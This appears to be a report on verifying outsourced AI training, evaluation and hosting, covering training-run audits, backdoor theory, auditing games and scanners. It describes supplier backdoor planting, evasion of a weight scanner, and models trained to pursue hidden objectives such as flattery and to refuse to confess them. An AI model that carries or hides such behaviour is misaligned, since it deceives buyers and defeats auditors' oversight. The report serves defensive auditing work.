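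If the supplier deviates from the specification in 1% of the segments, the buyer needs to recompute about 300 random segments for a 95% chance of catching it, by the same sampling formula used for datasets. In a run with 10,000 segments, this takes 3% of the original computing. Checking a shorter run takes a larger share. With 1,000 segments, ten of which are bad, the buyer has to recompute about 260, or more than a quarter of the run.

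These odds are enough to deter a supplier that wants to save money, because skipping 1% of the work saves only about 1% of the cost. They offer little protection against sabotage. If one step in a run of a million is false, the buyer's chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the buyer recomputes. That chance is 0.03% for 300 single steps and 3% for 300 segments of 100 steps each, and a 95% chance would require recomputing 95% of the run.

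A supplier can do harm by cheating on a single training step, because it can replace the weights with any others, including a version with a backdoor, and then compute every later step correctly. Further training can weaken a backdoor, so an attacker has a reason to make the swap late in training. A buyer should therefore always recompute the last few segments as well as the randomly chosen ones.

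Checking steps that look unusual also seems sensible. Xia and colleagues rank steps by sudden changes in the model's error and by how far the weights moved, and check more of the top-ranked steps. In 200-step fine-tuning runs on a model with 7 billion weights, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps that the supplier had skipped. In tests on a smaller model, this sampling method reduced audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate, but increased it by 38% for skipped steps. The team chose the sample sizes using its knowledge of which steps were false, which a real buyer wouldn't have. Checking unusual steps is a worthwhile addition to random sampling but can't replace it.

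An early version of this kind of check, *proof-of-learning* (2021), recomputed the training steps that changed the weights most and tolerated small mismatches. In 2022 and 2023, other researchers showed that a supplier could forge records that passed. A supplier that knows only the largest changes are recomputed can also keep its harmful changes small. Another method, from 2023, tests whether each checkpoint has briefly memorised the data that the supplier says it has just used. But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a model that has memorised the declared data may also have trained on undeclared data.

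Liu and Sharma's system records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step and replays random steps while training continues. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The replays run on the supplier's machines, controlled by a program that is scrambled to make it hard for the supplier to alter. The buyer therefore has to trust that the scrambling works.

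### Using several suppliers

A buyer worried about a single false step can order the whole run from two suppliers. If both follow the specification, and the arithmetic is reproducible, their final weights will have the same hash. If the hashes differ, at least one supplier has made a mistake or cheated, and the buyer can find out which one with very little computing. Computer scientists call this *refereed delegation*.

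The original method compares the two suppliers' hashes at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. A run of a million steps takes 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Hashes are small enough that each supplier can send many at once, so Arun and colleagues compare many per round instead of one. With 100 per round, three rounds are enough. The suppliers have to rerun the disputed stretches to produce the finer hashes, which adds about 1% to their work.

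The suppliers then send hashes for the individual operations within the disputed step. The buyer finds the first operation where the hashes differ, such as one matrix multiplication, and reruns only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model, so a buyer without a cluster can do it.

The main drawback is the price. If fixing the order of calculations makes both runs take 67% longer, the buyer pays for 3.3 times as much computing as in an ordinary run. The guarantee also requires at least one honest supplier. Two suppliers that collude can deliver the same bad model, and Arun and colleagues warn that two honest ones may suffer the same fault if they rent from the same data centre.

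Replicating only some of the steps is cheaper. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one cloud provider do the full run and others repeat short stretches of it. The method measures how differently the returned models behave, so their weights do not have to match. Honest models should behave very similarly, while each backdoored model should differ from all the others.

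They tested this in 15 experiments, each with 16 servers that trained small image classifiers, including one that sorts tiny pictures into ten categories. Eight of the servers were honest, and the other eight each planted their own backdoor. The method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly, the 99.6% that the paper reports. It caught all 120 malicious servers, and its one error was to flag an honest server as malicious.

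This result depends on favourable conditions. The malicious servers did not cooperate or share a backdoor, and the standard version of the test needed at least six honest servers. The team also classified all five servers correctly in an experiment that trained BERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic. But its preferred measure of behaviour works only for models that choose from a fixed list of categories, and the team knows of no equivalent for models that write text. Repeating just one of a run's 45 stretches on 15 extra servers takes a third as much computing as the run itself, and a backdoor that the supplier planted in a stretch nobody repeated would go undetected.

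### Secure hardware and mathematical proofs

Some suppliers won't let the buyer see the weights, for example when they fine-tune their own closed model on the buyer's data. An *enclave* can help here. It is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it, and it can sign a statement of what it ran. Large models do not fit inside one, and enclaves are slow. In one test, training a small image model entirely inside an enclave took 31 times as long as normal.

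*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that trains on ordinary GPUs and uses the enclave only for checking. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps. The supplier records the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the buyer their hashes. Later, the buyer picks some blocks, and the enclave recomputes them and reports whether the results agree, without showing the buyer any weights.

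Recording made training take 11% to 36% longer on models with 8 and 14 billion weights. It also used between 179 and 304 gigabytes of storage for 2,048 training examples on the larger model.

How well checking a sample of blocks works depends on how the supplier cheats. For the 8-billion-weight model, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would give the buyer an 87% chance of catching a supplier that skipped a quarter of the steps. If the supplier poisoned 10% of the examples, checking 20% of all blocks would catch it only 36% of the time, because the later layers process the poisoned examples correctly. Checking 10% of just the blocks that receive the data raises the chance to 98%. A change to 10% of the weights in a single step is the hardest to find, and a buyer that checks half the blocks has only a 50% chance of catching it.

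The enclave's processor rounds differently from the GPUs, so AFTUNE has to allow small mismatches when it checks training. In the AFTUNE paper's tests, an attacker had to change the weights by far more than the usual rounding error to plant a backdoor. That is reassuring, although an exact comparison would leave no mismatches for an attacker to exploit.

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust the supplier or a chip maker. It is a mathematical certificate that someone carried out a stated calculation, and the buyer can check it quickly without seeing the private data or weights. *zkDL* (2023) claims the first such proof for deep learning training. Proofs of every step can catch even one false step in a million, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) compares earlier systems,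 one of which needed 882 seconds per training step for a small image classifier. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes less than a second per step for a model with 10 million weights.

Proofs can cover larger models if training changes only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the rest alone. In 2025, Liao and colleagues reported proofs of adapter training for language models with up to 13 billion weights, nearly all of which stayed fixed.

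Two common methods reduce the computation that proofs require, but both verify less. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes systems that prove only a random sample of the steps, so a single false step is again likely to go undetected. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that the finished model reaches a certain score on inputs chosen by an auditor. These proofs leave out the training steps, so the computation they require does not grow with the length of the run. However, they don't show a buyer how the supplier trained the model, and a model with a backdoor could pass.

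| Method | What the buyer must hold | Whom or what it must trust | Extra cost | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying random segments (Xia and colleagues) | Data, full checkpoints, chips that can run the model | Nobody, for the segments it replays | The replayed share of the run, plus storage | Full audit at 7 billion weights; exact replay up to 14 billion, adapters only |
| Exact replay on any device (Donaghy and colleagues) | Data, checkpoints, one ordinary computer | Other auditors, for the steps it does not replay | Slower arithmetic, plus the replays | Pre-training, 1.61 billion weights |
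| Fingerprints with replay during training (Liu and Sharma) | The starting state and the supplier's certificate | The scrambled checking program | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion weights |
| Refereed delegation (Arun and colleagues) | Data, starting weights, a small computer | At least one of the suppliers | A second full run, and 67% more time for each | Training at about 1 billion weights |
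| Repeated stretches across clouds (Jia and colleagues) | Data, checkpoints, test examples | Several honest suppliers, and no collusion | One extra copy of each stretch per extra server | Image classifiers and BERT |
| Enclave checks of blocks (Jin and colleagues) | Data and hashes | The maker of the enclave | 11–36% more training time, plus storage and checking | Fine-tuning, 14 billion weights |
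| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The proof | The mathematics and the software that checks it | At least 10,000 times the computing | 13 billion weights, adapters only; about 10 million with all weights trained |

Replaying random segments is the natural choice for most buyers if the supplier will share its checkpoints. Ordering the run twice makes more sense for a small model where one hidden change could do serious damage. No one has shown that any of these methods works on a frontier-scale run.

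### What a perfect check leaves open

Even if a buyer could check every step of a training run and found them all correct, the model could still be bad. If the specification sets the learning rate ten times too high and the supplier follows it, the buyer's rerun will match exactly. Harmful examples in the agreed dataset will also pass the check, and Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude them from what their audit can detect.

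Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make the same distinction for governments. Even if one state could confirm that another had kept to a technical rule, someone would still have to work out whether the rule reduced the danger. They also list an unsolved problem that affects private buyers too, which is how to recognise code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

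Checking a training run leaves the widest gap when the supplier writes the specification. A buyer that lacks expertise may ask a training firm to choose the settings, and the firm could then save money by skipping trial runs. Checking the main run won't reveal the skipped trials. The buyer could order the trials separately and check them in the same way, but it would still need someone who can judge whether they were the right ones.

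A supplier could exploit even the random choices in training by doing several honest runs with different random seeds and delivering the one that suits it best. Jia and colleagues mention an attack that plants a backdoor just by changing the order of clean training examples. The buyer, not the supplier, should therefore choose the seed and the order of the data.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks. The software that generates these attempts may not produce the same ones again, so a replay needs a record of the attempts and their scores. If a faulty grader rewarded the wrong attempts, an exact replay will use the same wrong rewards, so the weights will match and the replay won't reveal the fault.

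## Checking a delivered model and an outside evaluation of it

A training run that follows its specification can still produce a bad model, so the buyer also has to test the finished model, or pay an outside evaluator to do it. Tests can show how often a model fails on a particular kind of input, but not that it behaves well on inputs nobody tried.

### What tests can establish

Suppose a contract requires a model to answer 90% of a certain kind of medical question correctly. If the test has 100 questions and the pass mark is 90, a model with a true accuracy of 88% will pass about a third of the time. If the test has 1,000 questions and the pass mark is 900, that model will pass only about 3% of the time. A supplier will want to aim for more than 90%, because a model with exactly that accuracy will fail each test more than 40% of the time.

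The buyer can estimate an upper limit on the rate of rare failures with the same sampling formula used for datasets. If the model handles 3,000 random requests of one kind without a failure, the buyer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of that kind. This is little evidence of how often the model fails on other kinds of request, such as the same questions in another language.

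*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on ordinary applications. But a dishonest firm could build in a backdoor that approves any application with a tiny change, such as in the last digits of the loan amount, and sell applicants the secret. Ordinary applications would almost never contain the right change, so the bank's test would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

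Testing every possible trigger is infeasible. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies a small language model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. That vocabulary allows about 5.8 billion billion four-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A tester with the weights can look for signs of a backdoor without guessing the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this search must fail in some cases. In their definition, the supplier can use a secret key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the output the supplier wants. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient program without the key can tell the model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" roughly means that the running time doesn't grow too fast as the model grows, which rules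 out trying every possibility.

The result covers every classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories, when the tester can only send queries. Such a tester can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that some calculations are easy to do but impractical to reverse, as most of modern cryptography does. A tester with the weights might notice something odd in the backdoored model, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

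The proofs that a backdoor can go undetected by a tester who has the weights and the training data cover only two narrow types of network, both with a single hidden layer that starts from random numbers. These proofs also need stronger assumptions, that certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions, or about patterns hidden in noisy data, are too hard for any efficient program to solve. The supplier only has to tamper with the random numbers, so a buyer could confirm the data and every training step and still miss the backdoor, unless it had supplied the random numbers or checked where they came from.

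Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key in one of these two constructions gives the supplier no special power. Somebody without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the backdoor does.

Their own theorem covers networks with many layers and holds however much computing power the tester has. It uses *total variation distance* to measure how much honest and backdoored models differ. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the tester gets an honest or a backdoored model. If the distance is 0.1, no test can tell which it is more than 55% of the time. In the theorem, the distance is roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, where the first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*.

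The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is random, compresses its input and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as in a digital image.

The backdoor's owner can also take any input and find another that is far from it but produces almost the same output, which could cause a false match in a system that compares images. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such a pair efficiently. Even unlimited computing doesn't expose the backdoor. A tester could then find a pair by brute force, but networks of this type without the backdoor contain such pairs too.

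Bogdanov and colleagues tested the idea only on a small network for pictures of clothing, and did not calculate how detectable the backdoor was at that size. They also suggest that a supplier could plant such a secret for an honest purpose, to prove later that it trained the model. A buyer could check the proof with two queries.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer may be able to remove a backdoor it can't detect. They compare this to people washing their hands without first looking for germs.

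The idea comes from older work on unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, asks the program for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60, and then asks it to add the two results. The 60 cancels out, so the answer should still be 42. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with about 100 different random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will be right about 99% of the time, even though the user never finds out which inputs were faulty.

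For machine learning, the proofs assume nothing about the delivered model except its average accuracy, which the buyer can measure. They also require that the correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as one close to a linear function or a polynomial, or one that a short series of yes-or-no questions can capture. A simple risk score might meet this requirement, but there is no reason to think that good answers to open-ended requests do, so the method is not yet a remedy for language models.

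More training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper proves that a supplier can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but can no longer be changed by gradient descent, the standard training method. A buyer would probably notice this, because the model couldn't learn anything new. A backdoor that survived while the rest of the model kept learning would be more worrying.

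### How far the theorems apply to language models

None of the proofs about testers who hold the weights covers an ordinary language model, in which training adjusts every layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention work from 2024 that extends such backdoors to some language models. That work relies on a method for scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use, and even its models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs.

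Who plants the backdoor also matters. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has to rely on training to teach the model the trigger. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a trigger simple enough for a model to learn this way is also simple enough for someone with the weights to reconstruct. A supplier that delivers the finished weights doesn't have this limit, because it can set them to any values. The theorems are therefore a better reason to distrust a model's supplier than a supplier of some of its training data. They don't show that backdoors in today's language models are impossible to find, so it is still worth looking for them.

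### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and others try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known one. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the scoring models used during training. For example, the model was trained on documents claiming that these scoring models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective.

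Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong. The three that had the weights and the training data all identified the hidden objective. The fourth could only send queries, and it failed. The game involved only one model, and the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it can't show which helped more.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the game and repeated it on 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They taught half the models the behaviour through example conversations and half through documents describing it. Then they trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

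The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. It worked much better on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%, than on models trained on conversations. Most of the gain disappeared for conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confessing.

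Tools that looked inside the model did worse than the best query-based ones, and a tool meant to push the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. These results may differ from those of the earlier game because the agent never had the training data and, as Sheshadri and colleagues found, often failed to use good evidence from its tools. A stronger agent might do better. A buyer should still ask for the training data as well as the weights, because people who had both have succeeded.

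Detection rates also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. The chat-only agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from another automated auditor, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An audit with one tool can therefore find one flaw reliably and usually miss another.

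### Scanning for backdoors

A scanner looks for signs of any backdoor without knowing what the backdoor does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs of poisoning. It relies partly on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples and reproduce fragments of them. AI News reports that it detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models trained to write insecure code.

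With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. Even a small rate matters when backdoors are rare. If one in 1,000 delivered models has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoored models but also flags 1% of clean ones, only about 8% of flagged models will have a backdoor, so a buyer needs a second check before accusing anyone.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a subtler backdoor, which responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely had anything to do with the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that Microsoft tested its scanner on models with at most 14 billion weights and mainly on fixed triggers.

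Khilar's scanner compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model before fine-tuning and those of a few clean fine-tuned versions. Five clean versions are enough, and the scanner doesn't need to run the suspect model. It looks for a token to which the early layers have become unusually sensitive. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the scanner picked "ledger" from the whole vocabulary. This method suits a buyer who has ordered fine-tuning of an open model, because the buyer already has the original.

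The scanner identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, and an adjusted version flagged none of six clean models. But when an attacker who knew the method added a penalty during training to avoid detection, the scanner failed on all eight models, even though their backdoors still worked every time. The results are also limited to models with fewer than a billion weights.

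A buyer who can only send queries can feed a model's answers back to it as prompts, hoping the answers drift towards a backdoor trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) found a trigger this way in 2.16% of rounds across six models, with false alarms in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. At those rates, a buyer would need about 137 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a trigger, and a clean model would have about a 21% chance of causing at least one false alarm over that many rounds. Results varied between models, and in one of the six, neither this method nor repeating the same prompt found anything.

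| Method | What the tester needs | Hidden behaviour found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner for memorised triggers (Microsoft) | The weights, and permission to run the model | 36 of 41 fixed-response backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparison of weights (Khilar) | The weights, the original model, about five clean versions | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors; 0 of 8 when the attacker trained against the scanner | 0 of 6 clean models |
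| Feeding answers back | Queries | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds |
| Repeating the same prompt | Queries | A trigger in 0.83% of rounds | 0 of 1,200 rounds |
| Audit agent with its best tool (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Queries, including plain-text completion | 58.0% of runs | Up to nine wrong guesses allowed in a successful run |

The longest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that scanning weights is fast and works best on small models with good reference sets. Reconstructing the trigger worked better on larger models but needed much more computing. The programme did not cover frontier models.

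Weaker backdoors, whose triggers work less reliably, can be harder to find. They still matter because an attacker with thousands of chances may be content with a trigger that works half the time. In one round of testing, the four best detectors separated backdoored language models from clean ones perfectly, but every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, the detectors lost very little accuracy on weak backdoors.

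Clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and note that attackers can exploit them too. A contract should therefore let the buyer reject a model with a dangerous trigger without proving somebody planted it. Asking the supplier to repair the model is a weaker remedy, since the programme found no way to be sure a repair had removed everything.

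A buyer who runs the model on its own machines can also monitor it for misbehaviour during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes experiments in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity identified almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. But the researchers had built these models for the experiments, and a model supplied by a capable attacker could be harder to monitor.

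### An evaluator's report as a delivery

Most buyers can't do all this themselves, so they order a report from an evaluator or rely on one the supplier provides. The report is also a component, so it needs its own specification and acceptance test.

The easiest check is to score the model's recorded answers again, which requires no access to the model. A second evaluator could also rerun the tests. If both evaluators are honest and use separate samples of 1,000 questions, accuracy scores around 90% will usually differ by less than 2.6 points, so a larger gap needs an explanation. The buyer can't check an average score alone, so the contract should also ask for the hash of the weights, the exact prompts and settings, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts per question, and all the transcripts.

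Publishing the questions would make a rerun easy but would also let suppliers train on them. TrojAI dealt with this by having research teams submit their detectors as sealed software packages, which the testers ran on models the teams had never seen. A buyer could similarly show the private questions to a second evaluator but not to the supplier. None of this helps if the questions are faulty, as many in published task sets are.

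Evaluation reports are hardest to judge when the evaluator found nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had success rates from 22.3% to 58.0% on the same models, depending on its tools. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and the evaluator never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator detects 58% of such behaviours and reports finding none in this model, the chance falls to 2.2%. If it detects only 35.5%, the chance falls to 3.3%. Either report is useful but far from enough to rule the behaviour out.

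A low score on a test of what a model can do may only mean that the evaluator gave the model too few attempts or poor tools. The evaluation report should therefore state how much time and computing power the evaluator used trying to bring out the model's abilities, and whether the score was still rising with more effort when the evaluator stopped.

A buyer can measure an evaluator's skill by planting test cases, just as it can with labellers. It could send the evaluator ten models with known hidden behaviours and several clean ones, mixed with the model it wants checked. New test models are better than the public AuditBench models, which an evaluator may have practised on. Ten is still a small sample, so an evaluator that finds eight of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

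### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator paid by the supplier has a reason to please the supplier, because it may lose the next contract if its report is unwelcome. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself.

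A buyer can copy much of this by choosing its own evaluator, paying a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and ordering a second opinion on a random part of the work. The buyer still needs the supplier to give the evaluator access, and should settle that before signing the main contract. An evaluator that also sells training data to the supplier has a second conflict of interest.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see training data and early checkpoints that no customer sees, and the 2025 auditing game suggests that this access is valuable. These pledges are not contracts with customers, and their value to a buyer will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators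 and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

Most of the duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, say how far outside evaluators were involved. The act as signed does not require them to hire an auditor, and it concerns catastrophic risks. A buyer worried about wrong medical answers or a backdoor in a loan model therefore has to put its own audit rights into the contract.

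### Letting two suppliers check each other

Sometimes a buyer is choosing between two models, and the correct answers needed to judge them are expensive to find. For example, checking a model's prediction of how proteins interact may take a laboratory experiment. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows how the buyer can use the rivalry between the suppliers.

In the simplest version, the buyer draws random inputs and sends them to both suppliers. Each supplier reports the correct answers and both models' predictions. If the reports agree, the buyer uses them to find which model makes fewer errors. If they disagree, the buyer checks one disputed value and then relies entirely on the supplier that got it right. This works only if at least one supplier is honest, as with refereed delegation of a training run.

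Measuring each model's error rate to within about one percentage point takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 inputs. If each input requires a $50 experiment, that comes to $500,000. The buyer in this scheme pays for at most one experiment, but the suppliers still have to find the correct answers and will include that cost in their bids.

Comparing the models takes less work if the buyer needs correct answers only for inputs on which they disagree, because the other inputs can't affect the choice. Suppose the buyer will accept a model whose error rate is at most 1.5 times the better model's, plus one percentage point. The suppliers then run the models on (1 + 1/0.5²) / 0.01 = 500 inputs and find correct answers for only 1 + 1/0.5² = 5 of them. Both numbers must be multiplied by a constant that depends on how certain the buyer wants to be.

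Canetti and colleagues also have a more precise version for comparing two models that both make very few errors. This version can require an impractical amount of work from the suppliers, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method avoids this. The simple version looks usable now for questions with one correct answer that somebody can establish, such as a laboratory result. It doesn't suit questions of taste, or cases where both suppliers would make the same mistake. The buyer should also check a few answers on which the suppliers agree, in case they are colluding. A model with a backdoor can still win the comparison, because the method compares only average error rates.

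## Checking that a hosted model is the one ordered

A buyer can choose a model carefully and still get worse answers than the model gave in testing, because the company that hosts it decides what runs on its servers. The buyer sees only the answers, not the weights or settings that produced them. The contract therefore has to describe the model in enough detail for someone to check that the hosted model matches.

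### What to specify

A hosting specification should fix at least five things. A host may depart from any of them to save money or by accident.

| What to fix | How a host could save money | What could go wrong by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by hash or dated version | Run a smaller or older model when servers are busy | An update reaches only some servers |
| Number precision | Use 4 or 8 bits per number instead of 16 | Two parts of the software use different precision |
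| Prompt template, the text that the host wraps around each request | Ask the model for less reasoning | The template is out of date |
| Sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token | Accept tokens from a small helper model without checking them | The software ignores the settings the customer asked for |
| Context length, the amount of text the model can use at once | Drop the earlier part of a long conversation | Short requests go to servers set up for long ones |

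*Quantisation* means storing numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory. K2-Horizon's largest model needs 758 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but would need only about 190 at 4 bits. Some hosts openly sell quantised models, which is fine if the customer has agreed to it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save resources, such as skipping layers of the network or reusing an answer to a similar earlier request. Customers can't detect any of these from the output text if the host does them rarely enough.

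### Running a test suite

The simplest check is to give the hosted model a set of tests with known scores. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, publishes their weights, so anyone can host them. In 2026 it released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes. The verifier has six tests, each aimed at a particular kind of fault:

| Test | What it involves | Fault it should reveal |
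|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Checking that the host enforces the required settings | Wrong sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, for about five minutes | Broken image handling |
| MMMU Pro | Answering questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME2025 | Solving competition mathematics problems with very long answers | Memory faults and damage from quantisation that short tests miss |
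| ToolCall | Deciding when to use a tool and writing the request correctly | Tool errors, which add up over a long job |
| SWE-Bench | Repairing software | Failures in long coding jobs |

A host must pass the first test before the others begin. The whole suite took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, or 240 GPU-hours. Moonshot AI has published its own service's scores on three of the tests for comparison, including 98.4% on AIME2025. It has not released the SWE-Bench test, which depends on a separate sandbox.

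Moonshot AI built the suite after users reported strange scores. It traced many of them to wrong sampling settings, but also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of an earlier model, Kimi K2, in which some hosts' tool use was only 61–72% similar to that of the *reference implementation*, a trusted copy of the model and its software. The measure was coarse, so these figures don't mean that a third of the answers were wrong. Moonshot AI also has a commercial interest in these comparisons, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* promotes its own service as much better at using tools.

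A public test suite is good for catching careless hosts. A dishonest host could recognise the test questions and run the model the buyer ordered only for those, so the buyer should add its own private questions.

### Bugs that the developer's own tests missed

Test scores can also miss faults that affect few requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The company took weeks to find the bugs, even though it had the weights and ran the servers.

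The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August to how the system spread its workload made this worse, and the problem peaked two days later at 16% of requests. The second bug came from a faulty setting on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes discarded the most likely next token. An earlier workaround had hidden it until engineers removed that workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

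Anthropic says its tests were too noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test can easily miss such a bug. As a rough example, if a model normally gets 90% of 1,000 questions right and a bug ruins 0.8% of its answers, the score drops by about 0.7 points. The standard error of the score is about 0.9 points, so the drop would look like random variation.

How much a customer noticed depended partly on where it bought access. The first bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform, and the other two affected only Anthropic's own service. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none. A buyer should therefore test from several accounts and at different times, and should keep testing, since an acceptance test on 1 August would have found none of these bugs. Anthropic has since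 said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

### Comparing the host's answers with trusted ones

Statistical tests can detect changes to a model that barely affect its benchmark score. They compare many answers because the software picks tokens partly at random, so the same model can answer a question differently each time.

A *two-sample test* needs only text. The buyer sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are. If both run the same model, answers from different sources should be about as similar as answers from the same source. One common measure is

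*(average similarity among the host's answers) + (average similarity among the trusted answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)*.

If the average similarity is 0.60 within each group and 0.52 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.16. Identical models should score close to zero, and the buyer can shuffle the answers between the groups to see how large a difference chance alone produces. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied a test of this kind to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the published weights. The test is much weaker when a host replaces the model for only some requests. Song cites a study in which it failed when the host did so for 20% of requests or fewer.

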